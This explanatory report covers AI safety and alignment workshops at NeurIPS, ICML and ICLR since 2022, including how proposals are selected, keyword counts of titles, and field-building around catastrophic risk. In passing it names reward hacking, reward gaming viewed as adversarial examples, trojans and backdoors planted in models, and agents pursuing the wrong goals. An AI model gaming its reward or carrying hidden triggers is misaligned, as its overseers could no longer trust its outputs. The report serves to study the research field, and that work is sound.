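# Safety and alignment workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR since 2022

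## What conference workshops are, and which research communities they might connect

The three main academic conferences in machine learning are Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, abbreviated NIPS until 2018), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Each meets once a year, and researchers in the field publish there much as biologists publish in journals. A paper goes through several months of peer review and, if accepted, appears in the conference's proceedings. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 15,407 papers from NeurIPS, 10,599 from ICLR and 7,979 from ICML, covering the proceedings from 2020 onward. The 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML were not yet available.

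Alongside the main programme, each conference hosts workshops, one-day events that their own organizers propose and run. Since 2022, some have dealt with AI safety, alignment (roughly, getting an AI system to do what people want), or the responsible development of language models, the systems behind chatbots. These workshops could in principle bring together people who tune language models on human preferences, people who fear that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe, and people who study the harms AI already does, though it is less clear whether they have done so.

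### How a workshop differs from the main conference

*Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, that year's workshop chairs, gives a fair picture of the format. A team of at most eight organizers writes a three-page proposal for a one-day workshop, adds up to two pages about itself, and lists the speakers it hopes to invite. Reviewers comment on the proposals and the chairs choose among them before any papers are submitted. The organizers of a successful proposal then issue their own call for papers, which lists the topics they want submissions on, and arrange their own reviewing.

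Workshop reviewing is lighter than the main conference's. The NeurIPS calendar for 2026 left one month between the suggested submission date and the decision deadline, and ICML left three weeks. Submissions are often shorter too. In *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, Araujo, Dieng and colleagues encouraged every workshop to open a track for "tiny or short" papers, such as a single follow-up experiment or a modest theoretical result. They hoped junior researchers would use it as a way in.

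Workshop papers are usually non-archival, and at NeurIPS all of them now are. They stay out of the proceedings, and their authors may publish them elsewhere later. This lets authors show unfinished work with little downside, but it makes workshops harder to study afterwards. Roytburg and Miller, for instance, worked from proceedings, so their data include a NeurIPS workshop paper only if it later became a conference paper.

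New subjects often appear at workshops first, partly because the selection rules favor them. ICML's chairs ask for topics that lean more than the main conference toward new ideas, open problems and interdisciplinary areas, and they tell applicants that the first or second edition of a workshop stands a better chance than the tenth. NeurIPS applicants have to answer the question "Why now?" A paper on an unfamiliar subject also has to get past reviewers who may doubt that it is a subject at all, whereas a workshop needs only a few organizers and the approval of one committee. The organizers can then pick reviewers who already care about the subject.

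Research on algorithmic fairness took this route. In 2014, NeurIPS hosted a workshop called *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, which covered the use of machine learning in areas such as employment, education and policing. By February 2018 the series had grown into a separate conference in New York, FAT* (2018), whose organizers expected more than 450 people.

The preference for novelty makes safety workshops harder to count. ICML's chairs give "AI Safety" as their example of a theme too common to make a proposal stand out, so organizers of safety workshops have a reason to choose a narrower name. Rooms are also scarce, and NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals for the workshops scheduled for 11 to 13 December 2026. The number of workshops on a topic thus depends on the chairs' choices and the available rooms as well as on how many researchers care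 about it.

### RLHF and preference tuning

Much of the possible common ground between the groups lies in one technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of it. That alone does not make it a useful or well-behaved assistant, so RLHF adjusts the model further using people's judgements of its outputs. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the procedure into three steps.

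1. Collect comparisons. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. Developers gather many such judgements.

2. Fit a reward model. A second model, r, learns to give each answer a numerical score that reproduces those judgements. A common choice is to assume that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

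   P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points for A gives about 0.88. Training adjusts r to fit these probabilities to the recorded choices as closely as possible.

3. Optimize the policy. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the system that acts, here the language model. Reinforcement learning changes it so that its answers earn high scores from r, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. The penalty matters because r only imitates human judgement, and a model under enough pressure can find answers that score well and are bad.

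Direct preference optimization and similar methods drop the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They train the language model directly on comparisons between answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that these methods still need a dataset of preferences.

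Preference tuning means adjusting a language model in either of these ways. Preference learning is an older and broader field that studies learning from comparisons in robotics, ranking, economics and bandit problems (where a learner repeatedly picks among options and sees only the result of its pick), as well as in language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. The paper that popularized today's method, by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017, still used the older name. People watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, rather than comparing chatbot replies, and picked the clip closer to the goal. This let them teach the agent behaviours, such as a backflip, that they could recognize but perhaps not demonstrate.

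This was a specialist subject for several years, until OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, about what followed. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled that problems a large share of the field had been working on disappeared in a day. At a leading conference a week later, people kept asking one another "What is there that we can work on?" A manager told Nazneen Rajani, then at the AI company Hugging Face, that the company had dismissed part of its research team and that everyone else would work on either pre-training (building a base model) or post-training (making that model follow instructions). *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) also describes an "existential crisis" among researchers in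 the field.

Preference tuning, which is part of post-training, probably appealed to university groups. Most academic laboratories could not afford to build a large model from scratch, but they could post-train one that someone else had released, and the direct methods that appeared in 2023 made this simpler. These circumstances suggest that many newcomers took up preference tuning because it offered research they could do, and that they brought no particular view about catastrophic risk. However, nobody in the interviews counts how many colleagues moved into preference tuning, and some went elsewhere. Julian Michael, for example, was a doctoral student in language processing when the upheaval began and now describes himself as an alignment researcher.

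### Three communities and one word

Preference-learning researchers have a method in common. When they write about alignment they usually mean a good fit between what a system optimizes and what a person wants from it. Kaufmann and colleagues illustrate the lack of fit with agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. In work on language models the sense is similar: the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines alignment as making a model's outputs match human expectations. (In older work on language processing, the word meant something else entirely, such as matching the words of a Chinese sentence to those of an English one.)

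The catastrophic-risk community consists of researchers, funders and organizations who say they work on safety because advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe or human extinction. Roytburg and Miller trace its ideas to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its technical programme to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That paper's five problems include reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check. Roytburg and Miller also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. This community treats alignment as the problem of controlling a system more capable than its makers, so that it still pursues the goals they intended and accepts correction. A chatbot that pleases its raters might pass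 the preference-learning test without solving this problem.

The AI ethics community studies current harms such as bias, exclusion and lack of accountability, and it sees alignment as a problem of justice. It asks whose values a system serves and who got to decide. Smart and colleagues, writing from this perspective, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. They fear that this reduces complicated, culturally specific ideas to a choice between two options. The finding is a problem for anyone who treats preference tuning as a way to give machines human values, but it describes one influential strand of the literature as its critics read it. The sample came from papers citing four well-known works, three of them on RLHF or its forerunners, and Smart and colleagues scored it with their own rubric.

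Relations between the ethics and catastrophic-risk camps have sometimes been poor, and Roytburg and Miller describe an argument from each side. Ethics researchers object that attention to speculative future disasters diverts money and talent from people AI already harms. Safety researchers answer that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for engineers to act on. These objections concern priorities and methods, so a technical result would not settle either.

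The shared vocabulary hides much of this. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) call "alignment" an empty signifier, a term from political theory for a word that rallies people because it has no fixed meaning. They found it used for agreement with human wants, intents, goals, norms or values, with revealed or idealized preferences, and even for the prevention of existential risk. A workshop with "alignment" in its title could therefore attract members of all three communities who agree on very little.

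The communities also overlap. One is defined by a method, another by a motive, and the third by a class of harms, so a person can belong to two. Christiano, for example, was the lead author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences and a coauthor of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Overlap between safety and ethics is also common, at least by a loose measure. Among authors with two or more papers in Roytburg and Miller's sample, 51 percent had published work that matched keywords from both fields. However, the safety keywords cover much more than catastrophic risk, and matching a keyword is weak evidence of commitment to a field.

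### Before 2022

Safety workshops at these conferences predate 2022. NeurIPS's *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, held in December 2017, listed learning rewards from human preferences among its topics, and three of its five organizers later coauthored the 2023 survey of RLHF's problems. ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, held in 2019, explicitly aimed to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. Its organizers put preference learning, reward hacking and fairness under a single heading, so its stated scope included all three communities, but the accepted papers were unevenly divided among topics. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, counted around 100 attendees and 35 accepted papers, of which 14 dealt with adversarial examples (inputs deliberately altered to fool a model), five with long-term safety or value alignment, and two with fairness.

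### What a connection would look like

It is easy to invite several communities to a workshop, as the 2019 workshop did. Finding out whether the later workshops connected anyone requires answering three separate questions, each of which needs its own evidence.

Programmes, organizer lists and accepted papers give some evidence of whether the groups attended the same events, but they record who was due to speak or present and little about who was in the audience. Author lists show whether members of different groups wrote a given paper together, and a coauthorship network, a graph that links people who have written a paper together, can show how common this is. Neither shows whether the coauthors met at a workshop or already knew each other. Finding out whether anyone's research or beliefs changed as a result requires evidence from before and after, such as publications, repeated surveys,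 or researchers' own accounts of why they changed direction. Even a clear change would be hard to attribute to a workshop, because the researchers most likely to sign up for one on AI safety are those already turning towards the subject.

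## How many workshops dealt with safety and alignment, 2022 to 2026

Judging by titles, only a few workshops a year dealt with safety or alignment. From 2022 to 2026, NeurIPS accepted between one and five workshops each year with a form of "safe", "align" or "responsible" in their names. A longer list of words, including "trustworthy" and "interpretability", gives between three and thirteen. Neither count rises steadily. The accepted workshops are a poor guide to how many people wanted to run one on safety, because proposals on all subjects more than quadrupled over the period, NeurIPS had rooms for a shrinking fraction of them, and the chairs avoided taking several on the same subject.

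### How the chairs choose

At NeurIPS, volunteer reviewers read the workshop proposals first. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops* (Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues, 2023) reports 127 reviewers, and by 2026 there were 353, but the minimum number of reviews per proposal fell from three to two. Reviewers comment on originality, likely impact, speakers, organizers and logistics. In 2026, Zamzmi and colleagues warned applicants that the chairs would not simply add up the scores.

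The chairs use much of their own judgment to balance the program. Sedghi, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*, wanted a spread of research areas and a mix of theory and applications, so proposals on popular subjects, such as reinforcement learning that year, faced stiffer competition. The 2023 chairs remarked on the number of strong proposals about large language models, and a year later Salim, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*, said they could not accept them all. Workshops on the safety of language models were probably competing in the most crowded area, at least if the chairs counted them as language model workshops.

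ICML's two workshop chairs in 2026 relied more on their own judgment and used no outside reviewers, as they describe in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026). One of them read each of the 247 proposals and rejected those with unconfirmed speakers, vague organizing roles or a topic that did not suit the conference. About 70 remained. The chairs were confident that all of these would have made great workshops, but the venue had space for only 44, so they had to turn down about 26. They grouped the remaining proposals by topic, compared similar ones side by side, reread them all and made the final decisions over several video calls. They acknowledge that their "personal taste as scientists" influenced the selection.

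ICLR relies on reviewers too, and its chairs also try to vary the topics. For 2023, Walcott-Bryant, Cintas and colleagues tried to avoid very similar or narrow topics in the hope of attracting a diverse audience (*Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2023*, 2022). In 2026 the chairs checked that the same topics, speakers and organizers did not recur too often. For the 2025 conference in Singapore, Sui, Alquier and colleagues wanted research groups from the Asia-Pacific region to be well represented (*Workshops at ICLR 2025*). A safety proposal can be rejected on any of these grounds, even by reviewers and chairs who think safety is important.

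### More proposals than rooms

The ICLR figures below begin in 2023 and the ICML figures in 2025. A dash marks a missing figure. The 2026 rates for NeurIPS and ICLR are based on valid proposals only. Including invalid ones, NeurIPS received 477 proposals and ICLR received 151.

| Conference | Proposals | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022 | 106 | 63 | 59% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 167 | 58 | 35% |
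| NeurIPS 2024 | 204 | 56 | 27% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | – | 63 | – |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 454 | 102 | 22% |
| ICLR 2023 | 51 | 26 | 51% |
| ICLR 2024 | 103 | 20 | 19% |
| ICLR 2025 | 122 | 40 | 33% |
| ICLR 2026 | 135 | 40 | 30% |
| ICML 2025 | about 150 | – | – |
| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 | 18% |

The number of workshops at ICLR depends heavily on the rooms and days available. In 2024 the rooms in Vienna could fit 20 workshops, all on a single day (Walcott-Bryant, Tadesse and colleagues, *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2024*). In 2025 ICLR added a second workshop day and accepted 40, although proposals had risen by only 18 percent. A topic with a constant share of the programme would have doubled its workshops with little growth in interest. From 2023 to 2024, proposals had doubled while places fell from 26 to 20. ICLR accepted 40 workshops again in 2026 because that was what the rooms in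 Rio de Janeiro allowed.

The number of workshops at NeurIPS fell from 63 in 2022 to 58 in 2023 because the conference dropped its online day, which had accounted for 15 workshops in 2022. The number of in-person workshops rose from 48 to 58. The 2025 total includes 55 workshops in San Diego and eight in Mexico City. Mexico City had a separate call with a deadline of 10 October, more than four months after the main deadline (NeurIPS, 2025).

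The number of NeurIPS workshops jumped to 102 in 2026, when the programme was spread over Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. Zamzmi and colleagues had estimated that Paris and Atlanta could each hold 9 to 13 workshops a day, or at most 26 each over two days. NeurIPS accepted 28 for Paris and 26 for Atlanta, so both were full. It still accepted fewer than a quarter of the proposals.

### Counting titles

The counts use fixed rules for workshop titles, because it is otherwise easy to decide afterwards that a favourite workshop belongs. The narrow rule counts titles containing "safe", "safety", or any word beginning with "align" or "responsib" (such as "responsible" or "responsibly"). The wide rule adds "trustworthy", "interpretable", "interpretability", "secure", "security", "red teaming", "governance" and "fairness". Each title counts once, even if it contains several of these words. The last column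 uses neither rule and counts titles containing "agent", "agents" or "agentic", alone or as part of a longer name.

| Conference | Workshops | Narrow rule | Wide rule | "Agent" titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022 | 63 | 2 (3%) | 5 (8%) | 0 |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 58 | 1 (2%) | 3 (5%) | 2 (3%) |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 56 | 5 (9%) | 9 (16%) | 2 (4%) |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 63 | 3 (5%) | 4 (6%) | 4 (6%) |
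| NeurIPS 2026 | 102 | 5 (5%) | 13 (13%) | 23 (23%) |
| ICLR 2025 | 40 | 3 (8%) | 3 (8%) | 1 (3%) |
| ICLR 2026 | 40 | 7 (18%) | 7 (18%) | 7 (18%) |
| ICML 2026 | 44 | 3 (7%) | 9 (20%) | 8 (18%) |

The workshop titles come from the conferences' own announcements and programmes. The count leaves out ICLR before 2025 and ICML before 2026, so only NeurIPS has a series over time. Sedghi and colleagues accepted 63 workshops for NeurIPS 2022 but named only 60, including one that had already been cancelled, so the true counts for that year could be up to three higher. For ICML 2026, Neu and Paquette's announcement lists 43 titles, while the later programme lists all 44, some of them reworded.

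The wide rule triples the count at ICML. It makes no difference at ICLR in either year, because every title containing "fairness" or "interpretability" also contained a word from the narrow rule. In 2026, the share of workshops counted as safety workshops is therefore much higher at ICLR than at ICML under the narrow rule, at 18 percent against 7, but slightly lower under the wide rule.

### Where the word lists go wrong

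Some matches have nothing to do with AI safety. *Responsible Communication of Machine Learning Research in Biomedicine*, accepted for NeurIPS 2026, counts because of the word "Responsible", but it is about how researchers report their findings. *Aligning Reinforcement Learning Experimentalists and Theorists*, a 2025 workshop, was meant to bring those two groups closer together. Its organizers mention human feedback only as one use of reinforcement learning. *Representational Alignment*, which ICLR first hosted in 2024 and has accepted every year since, is about whether brains and artificial neural networks represent the world in similar ways.

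Other workshops are harder to classify. ICLR's 2026 programme has one on making generative models satisfy real-world constraints and users' preferences. The models produce images, video and protein molecules as well as text, so this is alignment in the preference-learning sense, though probably not what most people mean by safety. Another 2026 workshop, on AI in finance, has "responsible" in its title and responsibility as one of its two main themes. Without the finance workshops, the generative-model workshop and *Representational Alignment*, ICLR's narrow count falls from 3 to 1 in 2025 and from 7 to 4 in 2026. Another reader might remove one fewer or one more.

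The narrow rule also misses workshops that clearly belong. *Red Teaming GenAI* (2024) was about attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. *Mechanistic Interpretability*, at NeurIPS in 2025 and ICML in 2026, covers how neural networks work internally, and its organizers say that the current lack of understanding causes significant problems for safety. ICML's 2026 workshop on technical AI governance covers evaluations, safeguards and access controls. The wide rule includes all of these, but it also includes a workshop on the governance of academic conferences, one on quantum machine learning and one on generating long videos.

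The narrow rule performs worst on NeurIPS 2025. It matches only one of the 55 workshops in San Diego, the one that introduces theorists to experimentalists, and a strict reader would therefore count no safety workshops at all. Yet the San Diego programme also lists *Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI*, one workshop on preventing the misuse of language models through unauthorized copying or retraining, another on connecting machine learning research with regulation, and the interpretability workshop already mentioned. The rule misses "Safeguards" because it matches "safe" only as a whole word. If it matched any word beginning with "safe", the year's total would rise from three to four.

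The other two matches that year were among the eight workshops that NeurIPS (2025) listed for Mexico City. One was on safe robots, and the other was on socially responsible and trustworthy foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many AI products are built on. Most of the conference's narrow count therefore came from the smaller site, which had a late and separate call.

Even the wide rule misses many relevant workshops. Its keywords don't match *Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2023), which dealt with hidden weaknesses planted in a model, or ICLR's 2025 workshop on building trust in language models. Workshops on preference tuning are especially easy to miss because organizers often name them after the training stage. ICLR's *Workshop on Scaling Post-training for LLMs* and NeurIPS's *Foundations of LLM Post-Training in Changing Environments*, both from 2026, match neither list.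 ICLR's 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that improve themselves, doesn't match either list. Its organizers mainly asked how to build such systems, but also how to govern them.

The count also doesn't show which community a workshop served. The narrow rule makes no distinction between a workshop on fairness in alignment procedures, a workshop on agents that might do irreversible damage, and *Child Safety in AI*. Some of the workshops most relevant to contact between communities have titles that don't make this clear. *Trustworthy AI for Good* was meant to bring the AI safety community together with people who work on social benefit and on policy, according to ICML's 2026 programme, but it counts only under the wide rule.

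### Did the number grow, and did the share?

At NeurIPS, the number of matching titles rose from 2 in 2022 to 5 in 2026 under the narrow rule, and from 5 to 13 under the wide one. The rise was uneven, so the apparent trend depends on the starting year. Growth from 2023 looks large. From 2024 to 2026, however, the narrow count was flat while the whole workshop programme grew by 82 percent, so the narrow share fell from 9 percent to 5 percent. The wide share fell from 16 percent to 13 percent over the same period.

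These numbers are very small to base a trend on. Both workshops that match the narrow rule in 2022 ran on the online day, which NeurIPS abolished a year later. Organizers could ask to be online, so this does not mean that the chairs thought less of these workshops. But an administrative change could have affected the whole count for a year.

In 2022 and 2023 together, 3 of 121 NeurIPS workshops match the narrow rule, or 2.5 percent. From 2024 to 2026, 13 of 221 do, or 5.9 percent. Under the wide rule, the share rose from 6.6 to 11.8 percent. The share roughly doubled on either measure, which is weak evidence that safety and related topics took up more of the programme. If three of the narrow matches had fallen in the earlier period instead of the later one, the difference under that rule would have vanished. The two clear false matches, on biomedical communication and on theorists and experimentalists,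 are also both in the later period, and dropping them lowers that period's narrow share to 5.0 percent.

ICLR's count rose from 3 in 2025 to 7 in 2026, the steepest rise in the table. The number of places stayed at 40, so the extra workshops displaced other subjects. But this is only one year-to-year change, the two years had different teams of chairs, and the corrected counts are 1 for 2025 and 4 for 2026. The count covers only one year of ICML.

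### Why the accepted workshops understate demand

The number of places grew much more slowly than the number of proposals, so the count of safety workshops could stay constant even as more were proposed. The announcements name only the accepted workshops, so outsiders cannot tell how many proposals were about safety. A rough estimate for NeurIPS is possible if we assume that safety proposals were accepted at the same rate as all the others. Two acceptances in 2022, at a rate of 59 percent, would then imply three or four proposals. Five acceptances would imply about 18 proposals in 2024 and about 22 in 2026. On that assumption, the number of safety proposals grew more than sixfold in four years, while the number of safety workshops went from two to five.

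The assumption is probably wrong, partly because of the limit on overlap. Zamzmi and colleagues say that when several strong proposals cover similar ground, they might accept one or two. Under a policy like that, fifty good proposals on the safety of agents would lead to about as many workshops as five. Past a certain point, the count measures how many separate subjects the chairs see within safety, and extra interest in any one of them doesn't raise it. This would make 22 too low.

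It may also be too high. Neu and Paquette mention ethics and governance among the many scattered topics outside the few extremely popular areas, and a proposal with few rivals on the same subject may have had a better chance of acceptance. ICML's programme that year included workshops on technical AI governance, law, culture, and what philosophers would accept as "trustworthy". If the same was true at NeurIPS, proposals on some topics close to safety research may have done better than average.

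The limit on overlap may also have made workshop titles more specific. NeurIPS had a *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* in 2022 and *Safe Generative AI* in 2024. None of the five narrow matches for 2026 is that general. One is on biomedical communication, and the others deal with agents, children, personalized memory, and alignment between people and AI systems that influence each other. But growing fields tend to divide into specialities anyway, so the titles alone don't show whether the limit had an effect.

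When a workshop series disappears from one conference, it is hard to tell why. Official policy at NeurIPS is that belonging to a series neither helps nor hurts a proposal, although the chairs want some new organizers and complain about applicants who rely on past success. At ICML, Neu and Paquette sometimes had to choose between a later edition of an existing workshop and a new group with the same topic, and they decided case by case. *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research* is in the NeurIPS lists for 2023 and 2024 but not in those for 2025 and 2026. It may have been rejected or moved to another conference, or its organizers may have decided to stop.

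Some workshop series move between conferences. *Pluralistic Alignment* was at NeurIPS in 2024 and had its second edition at ICML in 2026, and the interpretability workshop went from ICML to NeurIPS and back. Such a series seems to come and go in the count for a single conference, and a total for all three can count it more than once. *Agents in the Wild*, a workshop on the safety and security of AI agents, was accepted at all three in 2026, so the 15 narrow matches that year represent 13 different workshops.

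Finally, a count gives every workshop the same weight, although they vary widely in size. ICLR expected 3,685 submissions for its 40 workshops in 2025, or about 92 each. The first *Agents in the Wild* received 235 and anticipated 800 attendees, and the interpretability workshop at NeurIPS 2025 drew more than 600 people. These figures come from organizers applying to hold another edition, who had an incentive to mention them. Workshops on other subjects can be just as large. ICLR's 2025 workshop on world models, which are systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change, reportedly had more than 1,500 participants. Still, one safety workshop in 2026 could hold far more people than the roughly 100 who attended ICLR's safety workshop in 2019.

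### The shift of titles towards agents

The largest change in the lists is in workshops on agents, which here mostly means programs built around a language model that take actions over many steps, such as searching the web or running code. The word appears in no NeurIPS workshop titles in 2022, two in 2023, two in 2024, four in 2025 and 23 in 2026 (12 in Sydney, three in Paris and eight in Atlanta). One of the two from 2023, *Agent Learning in Open-Endedness*, uses "agent" in the older reinforcement learning sense of any system that learns by acting. At ICLR, the count rose from one to seven in a single year. By the same crude measure, these increases are much larger than any change in the safety columns.

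Workshop proposals shifted toward agents more than the accepted programmes did. Neu and Paquette counted at least 60 ICML submissions in 2026 with some variation of "agentic AI" in the title, about a quarter of the total. Many overlapped in scope and even in the speakers they planned to invite. The chairs accepted only a handful, to leave space for other topics. Eight of the 44 accepted titles mention agents, and some of those workshops are mainly about biology, mathematics or programming. If all eight came from the group of 60, a proposal with agents in its title had at most a 13 percent chance of acceptance, compared with about 19 percent for the rest. These figures fit the idea that chairs limit the number of workshops on crowded subjects. Outsiders can rarely see both the demand for a topic and the number of places it got, and Neu and Paquette give no equivalent number for safety.

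Few of these workshops are billed as safety workshops. Of the 38 agent titles at the three conferences in 2026, seven also match the narrow rule. Several other workshops deal with agents that fail, including ICML's *Failure Modes in Agentic AI* and NeurIPS's *Who Verifies the Agents?* Communities differ on whether to call this safety research. The organizers of an ICLR workshop on reliable agents worry about systems that schedule meetings or book travel based on made-up facts. Someone concerned with catastrophic risk is more likely to worry about a competent agent with the wrong goal, and might regard an agent's failure at its task as a product defect.

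Safety workshops have followed the field toward agents. Seven of the 15 titles that match the narrow rule in 2026 mention agents, compared with one of the 11 matching titles in the lists for NeurIPS 2024, NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2025. Three of the seven belong to *Agents in the Wild*, so the shift involves fewer than seven separate workshops.

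## Workshops and side events run by researchers concerned with catastrophic risk

The *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, held online on 9 December 2022 as part of NeurIPS, aimed to interest mainstream machine learning researchers in catastrophic risk. Anyone could submit a paper. The organizers offered $100,000 in prizes, half of it for authors who explained how their work related to catastrophic or existential risk. They accepted 133 posters, most of them on problems the field was already studying. Researchers with similar concerns have since run narrower workshops at the conferences, and they also hold smaller, invitation-only meetings nearby.

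### The 2022 workshop

NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* lists five organizers: Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini. Song and Steinhardt taught at the University of California, Berkeley, Carlini worked at Google, and Krakovna, who had co-organized ICLR's safety workshop in 2019, worked at DeepMind. Hendrycks had recently finished a doctorate under Song and Steinhardt and directed the Center for AI Safety, according to Hendrycks's own short biography in *ML Safety*.

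In a hiring notice, Oliver Z described the mission of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, as promoting safety and existential risk as subjects in the wider machine learning community. The center hoped that most researchers would learn the arguments for risks from AI and that a significant proportion would work directly on the relevant problems. People concerned with these risks call such efforts field-building, and the center's *Field Building* page includes the workshop among its projects.

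The workshop's four subjects came from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda that divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and the reduction of hazards in deployment. The workshop called the last of these systemic safety. Three of the paper's four authors became organizers, all but John Schulman, who worked at OpenAI.

The organizers also announced the workshop on online forums used by the catastrophic-risk community. There, they added examples that connected most of the areas to fears about advanced AI.

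| Area | Description for NeurIPS | Extra examples for the forums |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Reliability against adversaries and in highly unusual situations | None |
| Monitoring | Detecting anomalies, malicious use and unintended functions | Understanding the goals of advanced AI; finding networks that might suddenly change their behaviour |
| Alignment | Models that represent hard-to-specify human values and pursue them safely | Agents that accept correction and do not pick up unintended subgoals |
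| Systemic safety | Using machine learning against wider risks, such as cyberattacks | Improving how people form beliefs |

The organizers also explained to forum readers what an academic workshop was, presumably because they expected that many had never been to one. They believed that theirs was the first workshop at a leading machine learning conference to emphasize existential risk and discuss it explicitly. They may be right about the emphasis, but ICLR's 2019 workshop had included five papers on long-term safety or value alignment.

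In their description for NeurIPS, by contrast, the organizers did not mention existential risk and wrote only that "long-term and long-tail safety risks will grow in importance." But they were open about their interest in it. Before the submission deadline of 30 September, the ML Safety Newsletter advertised $50,000 in prizes for the best papers and another $50,000 for papers that discussed their relation to reducing catastrophic or existential risks. The Center for AI Safety, which gave the awards, put the event's budget at about $110,000, so the prizes accounted for nearly all of it.

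The workshop ran from 7 a.m. to 2 p.m. Pacific time, with six half-hour talks and a panel. Several talks were close to established research. Sharon Li discussed what happens when a model is given data unlike its training data, and David Bau discussed editing the knowledge stored in a model. Dorsa Sadigh's talk, on aligning robots' representations with those of humans, was closer to preference learning. David Krueger spoke on why goal specifications fail. Judging by its title, Samuel Bowman's talk, "What's the deal with AI safety?", seems to have been for people new to the subject.

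The 133 posters shared two 45-minute sessions. In NeurIPS's published list, 41 titles contain a word beginning with "robust" or "advers", and seven more are about out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike those a model trained on. Five titles contain a form of "align".

The workshop also had a few posters on the other two communities' subjects, preference learning and ethics. Oliver Daniels-Koch and Rachel Freedman studied what goes wrong in RLHF when some of the people giving feedback know less than others about parts of the task. Lev McKinney and three coauthors found that a reward model learned from preferences could fail when they used it to train a new agent from scratch, even if the agent trained alongside it had done well. Shalaleh Rismani and six coauthors interviewed 30 practitioners about managing the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and asked whether methods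 from safety engineering might help.

### How a workshop is supposed to recruit people

The strategy starts by restating a long-term worry as a problem that researchers already study. One such worry is that a powerful system will achieve high reward in ways its makers never wanted. The reward model is a neural network, so an agent that games its reward has, in effect, found an adversarial example, an input that fools the network. Krakovna reported that panellists at ICLR's 2019 workshop made this connection. Specialists in adversarial images already know how to find such inputs, so they can contribute without accepting any forecast about superhuman AI.

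Organizers encourage researchers to present their work by offering sympathetic reviewers, an audience and a line on a CV, and at NeurIPS 2022 they also offered money. Workshop papers are usually non-archival, so authors have little to lose by submitting work already under way.

The Center for AI Safety also used money in a similar way outside the workshop. It ran a $50,000 competition at NeurIPS 2022 on detecting trojans, hidden functions that make a network misbehave under certain conditions. At ECCV, a computer vision conference, it sponsored three paper awards for robustness to attacks other than very small changes to an image, including attacks that people can see. These awards encouraged work on an established subject. At the 2019 workshop, Ian Goodfellow had given a talk urging researchers to look beyond small perturbations, and a panel had recommended more work on realistic attacks.

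Next, the organizers asked authors to explain how their work related to the long-term concern, which was the purpose of the second prize fund. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide to doing so, had appeared in June, three months before the deadline. It acknowledges that many people think existential risk from AI is improbable, with some estimates in the single-digit percentages over the next century. It argues that researchers can still clarify the possible hazards in advance, and that most safety papers had done this only vaguely.

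After that, the organizers can only hope that some authors who read the arguments in order to write about them will be persuaded and choose a different project next time.

### The objection that authors can take the venue and leave the concern

The obvious weakness is that authors can submit and present ordinary robustness work without engaging with catastrophic risk. Many of the 2022 posters look like this. One offered a new way of augmenting training images for rare categories, another estimated treatment effects from observational data, and a third detected anomalies in accelerator physics data. Only one abstract in the NeurIPS list mentions existential risk by name. Its author, Paul de Font-Reaulx, argued that the aims of an artificial general intelligence might change during its lifetime. More authors engaged with the subject than the abstracts suggest, because those competing for the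 second prize fund put their analyses in an appendix. Even so, the programme resembles what the robustness field would have produced without any discussion of catastrophic risk.

This problem had already arisen at the 2019 workshop, where half of the near-term submissions were about adversarial examples. Krakovna noted that this skewed the accepted papers too.

The separate prize fund partly addressed this. To win, a paper had to engage with existing arguments for existential risk or with strategies for reducing it, so a vague sentence of concern in the introduction was not enough. An author could still write a good analysis without believing it. But the center hoped most researchers would know the arguments, and a cash prize for writing about them is a fairly direct way to get people to read them.

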